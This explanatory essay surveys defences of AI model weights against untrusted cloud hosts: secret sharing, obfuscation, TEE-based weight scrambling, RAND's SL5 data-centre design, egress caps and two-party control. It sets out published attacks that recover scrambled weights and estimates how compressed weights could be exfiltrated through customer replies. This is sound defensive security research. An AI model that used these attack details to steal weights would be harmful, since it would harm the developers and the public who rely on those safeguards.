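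The standard defence is to attach a tag to every value, equal to the value times a secret key. The hosts hold the key, the values and the tags only in pieces. If the key is 9, the tag for 35 is 9 × 35 = 315, which wraps around to 15. To change 35 to 36 unnoticed, a cheating host would also have to raise the tag by exactly 9, but it doesn't know the key. With the large numbers in real systems, its chance of guessing correctly is negligible. The hosts check the tags before revealing a result and stop if one is wrong.

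These checks need more data and computation, but the overhead is shrinking. Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025) built Mosformer, a three-party system that withstands a cheating host. They report that, once the input arrives, it runs about as fast as or faster than several semi-honest systems. They tested it on BERT and GPT-2, which are tiny by current standards. Most published systems still assume semi-honest parties.

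Protection against cheating does not prevent collusion. Two hosts can run a maliciously secure protocol perfectly and then add their pieces together afterwards.

### Missing information instead of missing permission

Secret sharing, like two-party control, is meant to prevent anyone from getting the weights alone. Under two-party control, however, the host already holds the whole model and can give itself permission to read it. With secret sharing, a single host can't reconstruct the weights because the other pieces are on another company's machines. Even the memory probe from TEE.fail would reveal only numbers that the host is already allowed to see.

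Splitting the weights also protects the developer against a rogue company as well as a rogue employee. Even if every manager and engineer at Google conspired to steal the model, they would still need a piece from Amazon or Microsoft.

An advantage of two-party control is that a person considers each request. The second host in a secret-sharing scheme takes part in millions of multiplications automatically, and nobody there judges whether any of them is suspicious. If its software sent pieces of the weights to the other host on request, the protection would fail without anyone at the second company agreeing to a theft. The software must reveal only masked values and final results, and the company must prevent its own staff from changing this restriction.

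### Would Amazon, Google and Microsoft stay apart?

These schemes assume non-collusion: the hosts never combine their pieces. Fan and colleagues list this assumption and the heavy traffic as limitations of multi-party systems. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are probably a better choice than most hosts because they compete with each other. A company that proposed a joint theft would give a rival evidence of a crime and would have to share the stolen model with it. If each company had a 2 per cent chance of deciding to steal in a given year, as Habryka's guess implies, the chance that two independently did so would be about 0.1 per cent. This estimate does not account for collusion, in which the companies' decisions are not independent.

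The developer would be unlikely to detect collusion. The two companies would only have to copy their two sets of files and add them together on a computer unknown to the developer. The service would keep running normally, and no log would show a request for a key, whereas a host that forges attestations still has to request one from the developer's key service.

Governments are a more serious problem. All three companies have their headquarters in the United States, so if the US government has the legal power to demand data from one, it could make the same demand of the others, possibly in secret. It could get the weights this way even if none of the companies wanted them. Using a host from another country would make this harder, but a second government could then demand that host's piece.

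An intruder could also defeat the scheme without any company's cooperation by breaking into two of them. The second break-in may be easier if both companies use the same vulnerable software or the same contractor. The weakest point may be the developer itself, because an employee who administers its accounts at both hosts might be able to reach both pieces, as might anyone who steals that employee's login. The developer should therefore use separate administrators for each host, which brings back two-party control among its own staff.

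The developer can make gradual theft harder by changing the pieces regularly. If it adds 20 to the piece 81 and subtracts 20 from the piece 56, the new pieces are 1 and 36, and the weight is still 37. An intruder who copied 81 in January and 36 in June would get 17, which is useless. This doesn't help against hosts that secretly keep their old pieces, because the two pieces from January still add up to 37.

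Adding hosts doesn't automatically make collusion harder. In PUMA, any two of the three hosts can reconstruct the model, so the developer has to worry about three pairs colluding, instead of the one pair in a two-host scheme. A scheme that needs all three pieces is safer against collusion but requires more communication between the hosts.

The developer can rule out collusion by holding one of two pieces on its own machine, since the host would then need the developer's help to rebuild the model. But that machine would have to do about as much work as the host's and be close enough to it for fast communication. A developer with such a machine could usually run the whole model there, much faster and without giving a host any piece.

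## Program obfuscation and cheaper ways of disguising weights

Program obfuscation would let the developer give a single host a disguised version of the model. The host could run it on any prompt and read the answers without the developer's help, but would learn nothing about the weights beyond what the answers reveal. With homomorphic encryption, by contrast, the developer has to decrypt every answer, because a host with the key could also decrypt the weights. Secret sharing needs a second host.

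Nobody can use program obfuscation to hide a language model's weights and still run the model at a usable speed. A substitute that needs much less computation is to scramble the weights, run the scrambled model on an ordinary GPU and use a small trusted execution environment (TEE) to correct the results, but researchers have broken most of the published versions.

### Why no method can hide every program

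The strongest form of program obfuscation, called black-box obfuscation, requires that anything someone can efficiently work out from the disguised program, they could also work out by sending inputs to a sealed copy and reading the outputs. In 2001 Boaz Barak and his co-authors proved that no method achieves this for all programs.

The proof relies on programs whose code can be used in ways that their outputs alone cannot. Suppose one program returns 77 if its input is 4821, and 0 for any other input. A second program takes another program, runs it on 4821 and returns 1 if the result is 77. Anyone who holds both can feed the first into the second and get 1. This works however well the developer has disguised the first program, because the disguised version still gives the same outputs.

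Someone who can only send inputs would have to guess the secret numbers, which is hopeless if they are hundreds of digits long, so they can't tell the first program from one that always returns 0. Someone with the code can therefore learn a fact that they couldn't learn from the outputs. Barak and his co-authors combined the two programs into one that no method can disguise in the black-box sense.

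The proof rules out a universal method, but it doesn't show that neural networks are impossible to obfuscate. The artificial examples in the proof have little in common with a language model. But nobody has proven that any known method achieves black-box obfuscation for a language model.

### What the weaker notion would promise

The same 2001 paper introduced a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation of Circuits and its Application in Security* (2022) gives the usual definition. Take two programs C₀ and C₁ of the same size, with

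C₀(x) = C₁(x) for every input x

The obfuscation is secure if nobody with realistic computing power can tell the disguised C₀ from the disguised C₁. *A Modular Approach to Unclonable Cryptography* (2023) also requires that the running times grow only polynomially with the size of the program, which rules out exponential growth but still allows enormous slowdowns.

The goal is easy to reach if running time is unlimited. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) describes an obfuscator that searches all programs of a given size, in alphabetical order, for the first one that computes the same function as the original. It turns two equivalent programs into the same program, so the output can't reveal which one the developer started with. But the search would take far too long for anything except a tiny program.

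Indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees less for a neural network than a developer would want. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the order of the weights but not the outputs. The obfuscation would hide which order the developer used, but that order doesn't need to be secret. The obfuscated model could still expose the weights if every program of the same size with the same outputs exposed them.

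The guarantee is stronger if at least one equivalent program of the same size conceals the weights. An obfuscated version of that program would reveal no more than the program itself does, and nobody could distinguish it from the obfuscated model, so the obfuscated model would conceal the weights too. Whether such a program exists for a large language model is an open question.

In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai gave the first construction of program obfuscation whose security rests on assumptions that cryptographers had studied for years. They built a form of functional encryption, in which a key reveals one chosen function of the encrypted data and nothing else, and earlier work had shown how to turn this into obfuscation. In outline, the host receives an encrypted description of the program and a series of keys. The first key turns the description into one of two ciphertexts,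 depending on whether the first bit of the input is 0 or 1. Each further key handles one more bit, and the last one reveals the output.

Each key therefore has to perform the next step's encryption under the current step's protection, which makes the method extremely slow. At 17 bits per token, a 128-token prompt for Llama 3 would take 128 × 17 = 2,176 steps.

Published running times come from older designs, whose security rests on less trusted assumptions. In 2017 Brent Carmer, Alex Malozemoff and Mariana Raykova obfuscated a small cryptographic function with a 12-bit input and about 62,000 gates, or elementary operations. This took them just under four hours, and running the result once took about an hour. One of the seven weight matrices in a layer of Llama 3 8B has 14,336 × 4,096 entries. Even if each multiplication and each addition counted as a single gate, passing one token through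 this matrix would take

2 × 14,336 × 4,096 ≈ 117 million gates

That is about 1,900 times as many as in the 2017 experiment. At the same speed per gate, one token would take 79 days to pass through this one matrix. The real time would probably be much longer, because the matrix takes 14,336 numbers as input instead of 12 bits.

### Scrambled weights and a small TEE

Most research on scrambled weights concerns models on customers' own devices, such as phones. A phone's owner is in the same position as a host, controlling everything except the TEE. A TEE on a main processor can protect the whole model, but it is slower than a GPU. *LoRO* (Xiong, 2025) reports that inference takes 112 times as long as usual this way, compared with 1.49 times for a scrambling scheme. In scrambling schemes, the GPU multiplies by scrambled weights, while the TEE holds the secret for unscrambling the results and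 handles the steps that need less computation.

Take again the small layer with the weights 2 and −1 in the first row and 0.5 and 3 in the second, which turns the inputs 4 and 2 into 6 and 8. To scramble it, the developer swaps the rows and doubles the one that is now on top. The GPU receives the rows 1, 6 and 2, −1, and computes:

1 × 4 + 6 × 2 = 16

2 × 4 + (−1) × 2 = 6

The TEE halves the 16 and swaps the two results back to get 6 and 8. This takes one division per output, whereas the GPU does one multiplication per weight. A matrix with 768 rows has about 10¹⁸⁸⁴ possible orders, so nobody could find the right one by trying them all.

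### How the scrambling fails

An attacker doesn't have to try them all, because scaling and reordering leave each row pointing in its original direction. If the developer fine-tuned a public model, the attacker can compare the scrambled rows with the public ones, since fine-tuning barely changes their directions. Suppose the public model's rows were (1.9, −1.1) and (0.6, 2.9). Cosine similarity, the usual measure of shared direction, is 1 for two rows that point the same way. For the scrambled row (1, 6), it is −0.35 with the first public row and 0.999 with the second, so the scrambled row clearly matches the second.

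*No Privacy Left Outside*, a 2023 paper, had already analysed an attack on ShadowNet, a scheme that adds masks to the weights before reordering them. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) then showed in *Game of Arrows* that the shared directions undermined a group of schemes. They attacked five of them on BERT, GPT-2 and the image model ViT, and report recovering the private weights with over 98 per cent accuracy. The attacker also needed less than 1 per cent of the original training set for further training. On average, the resulting copies scored 1.67 times as high as imitations made without the weights, compared with 1.70 times for an attacker who had the unscrambled weights.

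Wang and colleagues also proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which changes each row's direction by adding a different multiple of one secret vector. They argued that breaking it was as hard as learning with errors, a problem that underlies much of modern cryptography. A year later, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues broke it in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026). Because every row contains some of the same vector, an attacker can identify that vector by analysing all the rows together. Removing it makes the original directions recognisable again.

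The attack recovered between 99.92 and 100 per cent of the hidden order in six tests, without querying the model. On BERT it took about 12 seconds, and the copy matched the original's answers on 99.54 per cent of test inputs. Liu and colleagues also found that ArrowCloak's security argument ran in the wrong direction. To show that breaking ArrowCloak is as hard as solving the learning-with-errors problem, its designers needed to prove that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve that problem, but they had only rewritten ArrowCloak in the problem's notation.

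Using more secret vectors weakens the attack but makes the TEE do more work. With r vectors, the TEE's correction for each token takes about

r × (number of inputs + number of outputs)

multiplications, whereas the full matrix takes the number of inputs times the number of outputs. Over all of BERT's protected matrices, the ratio comes to r/512. With 512 vectors, the copy agreed with the original only 48 per cent of the time, but by then the TEE was doing as much arithmetic as if it had run those matrices itself.

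### Secrets used more than once

These attacks on the weights depend on a public version of the model. A developer that trains its own model from scratch could still be vulnerable to them if an earlier version had been released or leaked. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes an attack that needs no public model.

The main target is a system modelled on TransLinkGuard, which reorders the weights and adds random noise to some of the values that the TEE sends to the GPU. The TEE must later subtract the effect of that noise. Computing this effect for each request would mean multiplying the noise by the whole weight matrix, so the TEE stores a few noise vectors, for example ten, along with their effects, and mixes them in new proportions each time.

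Suppose there were only one stored vector, 3, 1. Every mask would be a multiple of it, such as 6, 2 or 15, 5. If the hidden values are a and b, an observer can subtract three times the second masked number from the first:

(a + 6) − 3 × (b + 2) = a − 3b

(a + 15) − 3 × (b + 5) = a − 3b

The noise cancels either way. The same principle applies with ten stored vectors, and the remaining values reveal the secret order. This is the same mistake as reusing a multiplication triple in secret sharing.

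Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one layer of Llama 3 8B in about six minutes and report that the attack scales to models with 405 billion parameters. They ran the attack on a simulation of the protocol. It requires a host that can feed the TEE inputs of its choice. Generating fresh noise for every request would prevent the attack, but was 37 to 55 times slower on real hardware. For a 128-token prompt, the first token took 187 seconds instead of 3.6.

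### A general attack and a new defence

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed that seven published schemes are special cases of one formula:

scrambled W = (W + S + L) D Π

Here W is the weight matrix, with each output's weights in a column. S changes a few individual entries, L adds multiples of a few shared vectors, D scales the columns and Π reorders them. A single attack worked against five of these schemes, including ArrowCloak and LoRO, and against all four operations combined.

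Zhou and colleagues then proposed a defence that mixes rows and columns with each other, with about the same overhead as ArrowCloak. The table gives the accuracy of the attacker's copy, in per cent, for four of their tests. In MNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. In SST-2, it judges whether a review is positive, and in CIFAR-100, it sorts images into 100 classes.

| Model and task | Attacker has the true weights | All four older operations | New defence | Imitation without the weights |
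|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-100 | 90.4 | 90.6 | 53.4 | 68.4 |
| BERT-Base, MNLI | 84.7 | 83.7 | 35.9 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, SST-2 | 94.1 | 92.4 | 66.9 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MNLI | 91.4 | 89.3 | 74.7 | 72.4 |

Under the new defence, an attacker using the scrambled weights did about as well on average as one who imitated the model, but this average overstates the protection. Where the scrambled weights give a worse result than imitation, as with ViT and BERT, a sensible attacker would imitate the model instead. On SST-2, the scrambled weights still gave the attacker nearly 16 percentage points more than imitation did, though part of this gap may be chance because the imitation figures come from single runs.

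Zhou and colleagues also tested the defence only against their existing attack, without adapting the attack to it, and they don't claim that the defence is secure in general. ArrowCloak also withstood the attack it was designed to stop. In *SLIM*, which proposes another new defence, Wang, Guan and colleagues describe existing schemes as either efficient but insecure, or secure but slow because they call the TEE so often.

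A developer renting recent NVIDIA GPUs has little reason to scramble weights, because those chips have a fast TEE of their own. Scrambling is mainly of interest for accelerators without one. The developer still depends on a TEE to protect the unscrambling secrets, and a host with a memory probe like the one in TEE.fail could try to read them.

### Imitation and unauthorised use

Even perfect obfuscation would let the host see the model's answers, and anyone with enough answers can train another model to imitate them. Wang and colleagues accept this limit and point out that imitation is possible even when a model never leaves its owner's server. Imitations did poorly in tests by Zhou and colleagues, averaging 62.5 per cent accuracy compared with 91.1 per cent for an attacker who had the weights, but they were trained on very little data.

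A host with an obfuscated model could collect far more of its output than a customer of the developer's own service could. A developer that serves its own model can limit each customer's requests and look for suspicious patterns, but it would not see how a host used an obfuscated model, which runs without the developer's help. At the speed that Asad and Grunseid measured for an unprotected nine-billion-parameter model, a single stream of text yields about 19 million tokens a day. Under homomorphic encryption, the developer can limit what the host collects by refusing to decrypt the output.

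The host could copy the obfuscated program and sell access to it rather than make an imitation. Obfuscation hides the weights but doesn't stop anyone from running the model, and the developer couldn't switch off the copies. The host would probably find it harder to train the model further, which would partly protect the safeguards built into it.

Scrambled weights have an advantage here, because they are useless without the TEE. In the usual design, according to *MirageNet* (2026), the unscrambling routines stay in the TEE and work only with the developer's authorisation. A developer could therefore withhold authorisation from a machine it didn't recognise. The program in the TEE would also have to limit or log requests, because an authorised host could otherwise send it unlimited prompts of its own.

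## RAND's 2026 design for a data centre built to guard weights

Instead of trying to protect weights from a host with cryptography, a developer can run the model in a building that no cloud provider controls. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published on 4 August 2026, proposes a facility that only runs finished models and aims to keep their weights from the most capable states. The design starts from an empty site and leaves out much of what an ordinary data centre contains, unlike the SL3 controls that RAND published three weeks later, which a company can add in stages.

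### Partitions and proofs

RAND designed the facility for SL5, the highest security level on its own scale. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the attackers at this level as institutions with the resources of a state and expertise years ahead of anything public. The paper says only that SL5 security "could plausibly thwart" such an attacker's top-priority operations.

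An attacker like this probably knows of flaws in common software that nobody else has found, so fixing known flaws is not enough. RAND therefore divides the system into strictly separate partitions, called "realms". An intruder who takes over the realm that receives prompts should still have no way to read the weights. Realms exchange messages only through fixed protocols, and RAND wants formal proofs that these protocols are correct.

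Such a proof shows that a program meets its specification for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs that someone tries. A single eight-byte field in a message can take 2⁶⁴ values. At a billion tests per second, trying them all would take

2⁶⁴ / 10⁹ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 585 years

Proofs are practical only for small programs, which is one reason RAND insists on minimal, purpose-built features. A proof also covers only the properties in its specification. It can show that the program rejects every message in the wrong format, but a message in the right format may still hide stolen data.

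Steve Comer of RAND and the consultant William Young had presented a similar approach in March 2026. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) describes how they began with a generic data centre, listed the steps it performs, and cut every step and feature they could do without. They then defined how each remaining part must behave, and repeated the process. The resulting design has fixed software, no networking, restricted physical inputs, very few people on site, and a service that runs intermittently and tolerates delays. They concluded that adding controls to general-purpose equipment has "limited upside".

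### Links that carry data one way

RAND's design connects the facility's parts with data diodes, devices that let data through in only one direction. A typical diode has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light detector at the other. The receiving side has no transmitter, so no change to its software can make it send data back.

On an ordinary connection, the receiver confirms each packet and asks again for any that went missing. A diode can't carry those replies, so the sender has to transmit extra copies. If the link loses one packet in a thousand at random, sending each packet three times reduces the chance of losing all three copies to one in a billion.

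Srinivasan and Vasu (2026), in *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing*, propose a more radical use of one-way links: a terminal that runs a model locally and receives data by broadcast or through a diode, with no return path to any outside network. (They have applied for a patent on parts of this design.) This works for a person sitting at the terminal, but a data centre with distant users also needs an outgoing link to send answers, and the weights could leave through that link.

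### One prompt in, one answer out

In a simple facility built on these principles, a prompt might travel like this:

1. A computer outside the secure area turns the user's text into tokens and puts them into a message of fixed format.
2. The message passes through the incoming diode to a small checking program. This program rejects anything that doesn't fit the format, such as a message that is too long or contains a number that is not a valid token.
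3. The checker passes the tokens to the partition that runs the model. The software there is fixed, so a prompt can't install anything.
4. The model's answer goes to a separate partition, which checks the format again, counts the bits and holds the answer until the facility is due to release it.
5. The answer leaves through the outgoing diode, and a computer outside turns the tokens back into text.

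A 500-token answer at 17 bits per token is 8,500 bits. Even a very slow link of one megabit per second carries that in less than a hundredth of a second. Any long delay would come from the schedule for releasing answers or the queue for the model.

The data centre has to load weights quickly but never has to send them out. A 1.6-terabyte model arrives in about 21 minutes over an incoming link of ten gigabits per second, while sending it out at one megabit per second would take 148 days.

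### How a cap on outgoing data works

A diode restricts the direction of data but not the amount, so an attacker who had taken over the inner machines could send weights out in place of answers. A limit on outgoing data (an egress limit) restricts how much the attacker can steal, however they got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that an adversary cannot steal more than 10 gigabytes if only 10 gigabytes leave the data centre.

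Suppose the weights fill one terabyte and the outgoing link is capped at one megabit per second:

10¹² bytes × 8 = 8 × 10¹² bits

8 × 10¹² bits / 10⁶ bits per second = 8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 93 days

A thief using the whole link would need three months to copy the weights and would block every answer during that time, which users would notice on the first day. Using only a tenth of the link would stretch the theft to about two and a half years.

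The cap has to cover all traffic leaving the site combined. With ten links of one megabit per second each, the 93 days shrink to nine. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that draws on 21 security experts, warns that weights can also bypass the main connection and leave through the separate networks administrators use to manage the machines, or through covert channels.

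### What compression and many accounts change

A thief can shrink the weights before sending them. Brown, Rivera and colleagues point out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) that a thief can compress a model much further than a company that needs the compressed model to work immediately, because the thief can repair the damage later with further training.

They replaced groups of weights with entries from a short table of typical values, then retrained the result. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 56.5 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. At 1.15 bits per weight, and after training on a billion tokens, it still scored 54.9. The researchers call this 16-fold compression compared with the usual 16 bits, although the exact ratio is nearer 14. A thief gains less if the developer already stores the weights in a compact format. For a one-terabyte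 file and a cap of one megabit per second:

| Format of the file | Weights in one terabyte | Time without compression | Time at 1.15 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bytes per weight | 0.5 trillion | 93 days | 7 days |
| One byte | 1 trillion | 93 days | 13 days |
| Half a byte | 2 trillion | 93 days | 27 days |

How well this works on a large model is uncertain. A seven-billion-parameter model that was retrained much less fell from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent when compressed to about 1.5 bits per weight. Brown and colleagues suggest that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 might shrink 160-fold, but they measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not how well the model performed.

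The researchers also estimate how long it would take to steal a large model through its ordinary answers. They assume an intruder who has already reached the plaintext weights on a server and hides them in the replies to fake customer accounts. The time in days is

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

where M is the model's size in bits, c is the fraction left after compression, E is the number of bits sent to each user per day, N is the number of fake accounts, and s is the share of each reply that can hold hidden data. The next table uses their figures for a model with 1.8 trillion two-byte parameters, with their upper limits of 200,000 fake accounts and a tenth of each reply.

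| Daily output per user | Time without compression | Time with 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same plus 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

If the developer has a 0.1 per cent chance of noticing the theft on any given day, an intruder who steals the model through text alone has a 0.25 per cent chance of finishing undetected. Compressing the model thirty-two-fold raises that chance to 83 per cent. The detection rate is an assumption, and the researchers acknowledge that heavier traffic might make discovery more likely. Compression that strong would also damage the model. When the small test model was compressed to a similar level, 0.58 bits per weight, its score fell from 56.5 to 48.4 per cent.

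The kind of output affects how fast the link must be even more than compression does. A facility that guards a valuable model should probably send only text and leave speech and images to machines elsewhere, so that its link can stay slow.

### Why the cap suits a small service

Ten pages of text come to about 240,000 bits, so a link of one megabit per second could carry that much for 360,000 people every day:

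86,400 seconds × 10⁶ bits per second / 240,000 bits ≈ 360,000

This is generous for a government department. But a public service with 100 million such users would need about 278 megabits per second, enough to send out a terabyte in eight hours. A thief using only a tenth of that traffic could steal a terabyte in a little over three days, even without compression.

Compressing the answers would allow a lower cap. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also describes a setup in which a weaker model outside the secure area writes the full answer, and the guarded model only answers the weaker model's questions in a limited number of bits. If each request released ten bits, stealing a terabyte would take 800 billion requests. Answer quality would then depend on how much ten bits could help the weaker model.

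### Anthropic's limits and the owner of the network

Anthropic has limited outgoing data since May 2025 as part of its ASL-3 protections. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, its systems can block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests that someone is copying weights. Anthropic expected the limits to eventually become low enough to make undetected theft very difficult, even for an attacker who had "otherwise significantly compromised" its systems. Anthropic also says that setting the limits forced it to find out how data leaves its internal systems, which improved its ability to detect intruders.

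Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* said in 2026 that the company had been working to improve its ASL-3 safeguards since then, but outsiders can learn little from this about how low the limits are now. The limits have a more modest purpose than RAND's design, because Anthropic aimed its ASL-3 security at attackers other than states.

A limit on outgoing data does not stop a host from taking the weights, because the host owns the switches and cables. It can raise the limit, add another connection or copy the weights to a machine inside the same building. Brown and colleagues similarly exclude anyone with physical access from their estimates, because such a person could carry the weights out on a USB drive. If an untrustworthy host runs the building, it could also replace one of RAND's diodes with an ordinary cable.

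If weights are stolen, a watermark can help the developer identify the culprit. Brown and colleagues slightly changed some weights to encode when and where a particular copy was made. This took a tenth of a second on one GPU, and the mark survived some further training. A developer could give Amazon's copy a different mark from Google's. But the developer would need to obtain the stolen weights to read the mark, and the researchers did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it.

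### Why RAND does not recommend it for general service

RAND accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for most uses. It recommends such facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

Fixed software seriously restricts a commercial developer. Inference software changes often, partly because each improvement lowers the cost of every answer, and a secure facility would have to go without those savings until its next approved update. Thiergart and colleagues want standards for frontier AI development to be "productivity-optimised and updateable", which is hard to achieve with fixed software. RAND's design avoids some of this conflict by covering only inference, since a finished model needs far fewer changes than one in training.

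Keeping people out of the building also means that the facility needs spare hardware. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a facility has 1,000 GPUs, 5 per cent fail each year, and technicians may enter once every three months. About 12 GPUs will fail between visits. If each failure stops a server with eight GPUs, nearly 100 GPUs may be idle by the time the technicians arrive, so the facility needs about 10 per cent more hardware than it uses.

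An intelligence agency that wants a model to analyse secret documents may accept such costs and an hour's wait for an answer, but a company selling a chatbot or a coding assistant would lose its customers if it imposed them.

Emergency response fits less easily because rescue services need answers quickly, while Comer and Young chose a system that tolerates delays and runs intermittently. RAND wants to protect the model from manipulation as well as theft, so presumably the attraction for emergencies is that its answers would be trustworthy during a cyberattack. But a single guarded building can also be a target, and data diodes don't protect it from physical attack. According to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026), Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, and debris from a drone damaged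 a third in Bahrain, causing regional outages. An emergency service would need at least two sites, each holding a copy of the weights.

### Whether anyone could build it today

RAND says that these facilities "can be implemented today using proven technologies". This is a large change from RAND (2024), which said that some of the measures needed against the most capable states were not yet feasible. Data diodes and formal proofs are established techniques, but RAND also recommends that interested organisations begin detailed design and prototyping. This suggests that the parts exist today but nobody has yet shown that a whole facility can withstand a state.

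Thiergart was less optimistic in the undated talk *Security*, saying that the field was "not on track" to have the option of deploying SL5. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, covers sealed hardware modules that would hold the weights and resist tampering by the best-equipped states. It reports that leading firms expect the tamper resistance to take 18 months to four years to develop. The existing standard, FIPS 140-3, was not explicitly written to address such attackers. A suitable module would need to erase its secrets when it detects an intrusion and prevent attackers from reading them through its power use or electromagnetic emissions.

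These claims are compatible if the building provides the protection that the module cannot yet provide. Guards and locked doors keep a memory probe like the one in TEE.fail away from the hardware, so the chips don't have to resist it. The facility's security then depends heavily on whoever controls physical access.

The same agenda proposes an accelerator that can only run inference. It would hold the weights in one area and the inputs, intermediate values and outputs in another. Fixed pathways would connect the two areas, and the chip would have no general-purpose commands that could copy the weights. This would suit RAND's approach well, but a developer would have to commission a new chip and might not be able to use it for later models with a different architecture.

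### Data centres for a single developer

Developers already have very large data centres built around their needs, mainly to get enough computing power. Help Net Security reports that a joint Anthropic and Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws an estimated 751 megawatts. A site in Abilene, Texas, for OpenAI and Oracle draws about 295 megawatts.

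A dedicated site keeps other customers away from the developer's machines and makes unusual traffic easier to recognise. But if a cloud company such as Amazon or Oracle operates the hardware, the developer must still trust anyone there who can install firmware, open a server or change the network. This is true even if the developer owns the building.

A developer could lease a building and own and operate everything in it. The landlord would have far less access than a host, although it might still control the doors and the power supply. Compared with RAND's design, such a site could update its software freely and serve millions of users. But this would require a fast connection, so the cap on outgoing data would give little protection against a competent intruder.

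elsiejang1 notes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that a secure site does not protect a model if another copy runs somewhere less secure. If Anthropic moved Claude into its own facility but left copies with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, those companies would have the same access as before. To protect its most capable model this way, a developer would have to keep it off rented machines altogether and give up the customers who buy it through cloud providers.

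### Builders, suppliers and the developer's own staff

Without a cloud host, the developer has to trust the people who build and equip the facility. An electrician could install an extra cable, or a supplier could deliver a network card with a hidden transmitter. Large cloud providers have years of experience checking for such things, while a developer building its first data centre has to learn how or hire people who know. A small company's own data centre could well be less secure than a rented machine.

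The developer's employees also take over the work the host's staff used to do. They hold the keys to the building, approve new software and set the limit on outgoing data. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) lists both sophisticated insiders and states among the threats to data centres that train frontier models. A state may find it easier to recruit an employee than to break through a diode.

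Two-party control therefore has more to protect in such a facility. It can also cover more, because in its own building the developer can apply the rule to firmware and hardware that a host would otherwise control. The developer can require two people to open the server room, replace a diode, install firmware or change the cap. Both should understand the equipment, because someone who can't tell a diode from an ordinary transceiver wouldn't notice if one were swapped for the other.

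Having few people on site makes the rule much stronger. With 100 employees, the earlier calculation gave a yearly risk of 0.46 per cent that an attacker would control at least two of them. With only ten employees and the same 0.001 chance for each:

1 − 0.999¹⁰ − 10 × 0.001 × 0.999⁹ ≈ 0.000045, or 0.0045 per cent

Cutting the staff from 100 people to 10 cuts the risk to about a hundredth, because the number of possible pairs falls from 4,950 to 45. This again assumes that people are compromised independently of each other. Ten people who work the same shifts in a closed building probably know each other well, and a determined state could put pressure on two of them at once. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year of an event that compromises several of them together, the total annual risk is also about 1 per cent, almost all of it from that event.
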